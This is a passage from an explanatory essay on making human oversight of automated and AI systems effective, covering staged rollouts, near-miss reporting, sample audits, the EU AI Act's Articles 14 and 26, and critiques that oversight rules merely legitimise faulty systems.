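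The criteria for stopping should be set before the release begins, when nobody yet has a schedule to defend. For a fault that could kill someone, one occurrence might be enough. Common, minor errors need a threshold that allows for chance. If the old system gets 1% of decisions wrong, an equally good new one would make about 30 errors in its first 3,000 decisions. It would make 42 or more only about 2% of the time, so 42 errors would be a reasonable point to stop and investigate.

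A small first stage may miss faults that depend on scale. Thirty robotaxis in San Francisco would not have overwhelmed Waymo's 70 assistants during a blackout. The first customers may also be unusually skilled, or the trial may fall in a quiet season. Each stage should therefore last long enough to include some difficult conditions. The company also has to be able to go back to the old system, which is impossible if it has already dismissed the people who ran it.

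### Near-miss reports

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

The United States has had such a system since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report dangerous events to NASA, which removes the names and publishes what other crews need to know. NASA runs the system because people may not trust the aviation regulator with their mistakes. The regulator generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

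Reporting increases the chance that people recognise a near miss and correct its cause. In the earlier example, the chance of correcting the fault before it does harm would rise from 47% to 82% if people recognised half of the near misses instead of 1 in 10.

Voluntary reports don't show how common a problem is, because a rise in reports may mean only that more people have decided to report. They also depend on someone noticing the problem, and the officers of the Royal Majesty could not have reported that their GPS had lost its signal because they didn't know.

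### Checking a random sample

An audit of randomly chosen actions can find faults that nobody noticed at the time. If 1 action in 1,000 is faulty, the chance that a sample of *n* actions contains no fault is 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, as for a clean test record. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

| Actions checked | Chance of finding at least one fault |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | 10% |
| 500 | 39% |
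| 1,000 | 63% |
| 2,995 | 95% |
| 4,603 | 99% |

An auditor therefore has to check about 3,000 actions for a 95% chance of finding a fault, which takes 50 hours at one minute each. As in test trials, an auditor who recognises only half of the faults has to check twice as many actions. An auditor who finds one fault also learns little about how many there are. Three faults in 3,000 actions are consistent with a true rate from about 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000.

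Auditors can avoid most of this work by choosing the sample better. Suppose all the faults affect one group of people who account for 5% of cases, and 1 in 50 of the group's cases is faulty. A sample of 150 cases from that group gives the same 95% chance of finding a faulty case as 3,000 from the whole population. But this only works if the auditor suspects the right group, so some of the sample should still be drawn at random from the whole population.

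The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, accepts reviewing only a sample of decisions when there are too many to review each one. But it warns that the harm may already have happened by the time anyone checks, and that people whose cases are not in the sample may have no way to get an error corrected. It recommends checking more cases when the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

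Auditors should examine the operators' decisions as well as the machine's. EDPS cites an audit that found police officers in 95% of cases followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. That figure alone doesn't show whether the officers had good reason to trust the system or followed it out of habit. To distinguish the two, Reid and colleagues suggest giving reviewers plenty of time to judge past cases, then comparing their answers with those people gave under a normal workload. The difference is an estimate of how many faults people miss because of the workload.

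All of this requires good records. If several agents share one account, an auditor can't tell which of them acted, or for whom. Reid and colleagues want each agent to have its own identity and the log to include what agents passed to one another. Even with a complete log, an auditor may not find a single culprit when the harm resulted from many actions that were each reasonable.

### What Article 14 requires

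The EU's AI Act requires human supervision of "high-risk" AI systems. These include some systems that can seriously affect people, such as those that rank job applicants or judge creditworthiness, and systems that serve as safety components in certain products, such as medical devices. A programmer's coding agent would usually not count as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the designers' duties. They must build a high-risk system so that people can supervise it effectively while it is in use. Depending on the risk, the people responsible must be able to:

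- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its decision
- stop it with a button or similar control that brings it to a safe state.

Awareness of automation bias is the weakest protection listed in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, since programmers who had heard of problems with agents were no more careful about approving actions. The ability to stop the system works only if the system has a safe state and the operator notices the danger in time. Article 14 sets no limit on how many decisions one person may supervise and no minimum share of errors that they must catch.

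For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. If each person accepts 20% of false matches and their errors are unrelated, only 4% will get past both. If the second person trusts the first, the figure stays at 20%. The EDPS notes that two people can judge at the same time without seeing each other's answers, which avoids this problem.

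The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep each system's logs for at least six months, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents immediately.

The general starting date for these duties was August 2, 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

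The EDPS's 2025 guidance is more specific about what makes supervision work, although it isn't an interpretation of the law. Its four conditions, based on research by Sterz and others, are that operators have a means of intervening, the information to judge a decision, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the job. A company can satisfy the first two with good software, but the others depend on how it treats its staff.

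Staff who are allowed to overrule a program may not be free to do so in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used a program that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they were overworked and poorly trained, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated demands for repayment, many employees approved the notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

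### Do oversight rules legitimise faulty systems?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring people to oversee these algorithms can make matters worse. People can't reliably correct an algorithm's errors, so their supervision does little to reduce the harm. But the requirement reassures officials and the public, which lets agencies adopt faulty systems they might otherwise have rejected and avoid responsibility for the results.

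The argument depends on how a rule affects both the harm from each system and the number of systems in use. If supervision prevents 10% of the harm but the reassurance it gives leads agencies to adopt 20% more systems, total harm rises by 8%. If agencies would have adopted the systems anyway, even poor supervision reduces harm slightly. The experiments on approval support Green's claim that people miss many errors. It is harder to establish whether oversight rules lead agencies to adopt more systems, because nobody can observe what the same agency would have done without the rule.

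EDPS cites the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's idea that an operator can become a "moral crumple zone". Such an operator absorbs the blame for an accident and protects the technology's reputation, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The blame had some basis, but Uber had designed a job in which distraction was likely. A company that can pass the blame to an employee has less reason to correct such faults.

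A defender of Article 14 could reply that it puts the main duties on companies. It requires a system that people can supervise effectively, and Article 26 requires staff with the training and authority to supervise it. A company that gives one exhausted person an endless queue of decisions would not comply, even if that person approved every one. These duties could also help an engineer get money for a better display, or a manager get money for more reviewers.

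The reply works only if regulators check more than the paperwork. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies asked about supervision tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. If regulators accept the chart, Green will be right about the false reassurance. Johann Laux, a legal scholar whose proposals EDPS describes, would require organisations to justify their use of an automated system and publish tests of how well people supervise it. A company that had to publish a catch rate of 13.6% would be under pressure to improve its requests, hire more reviewers or stop presenting human approval as a safeguard.
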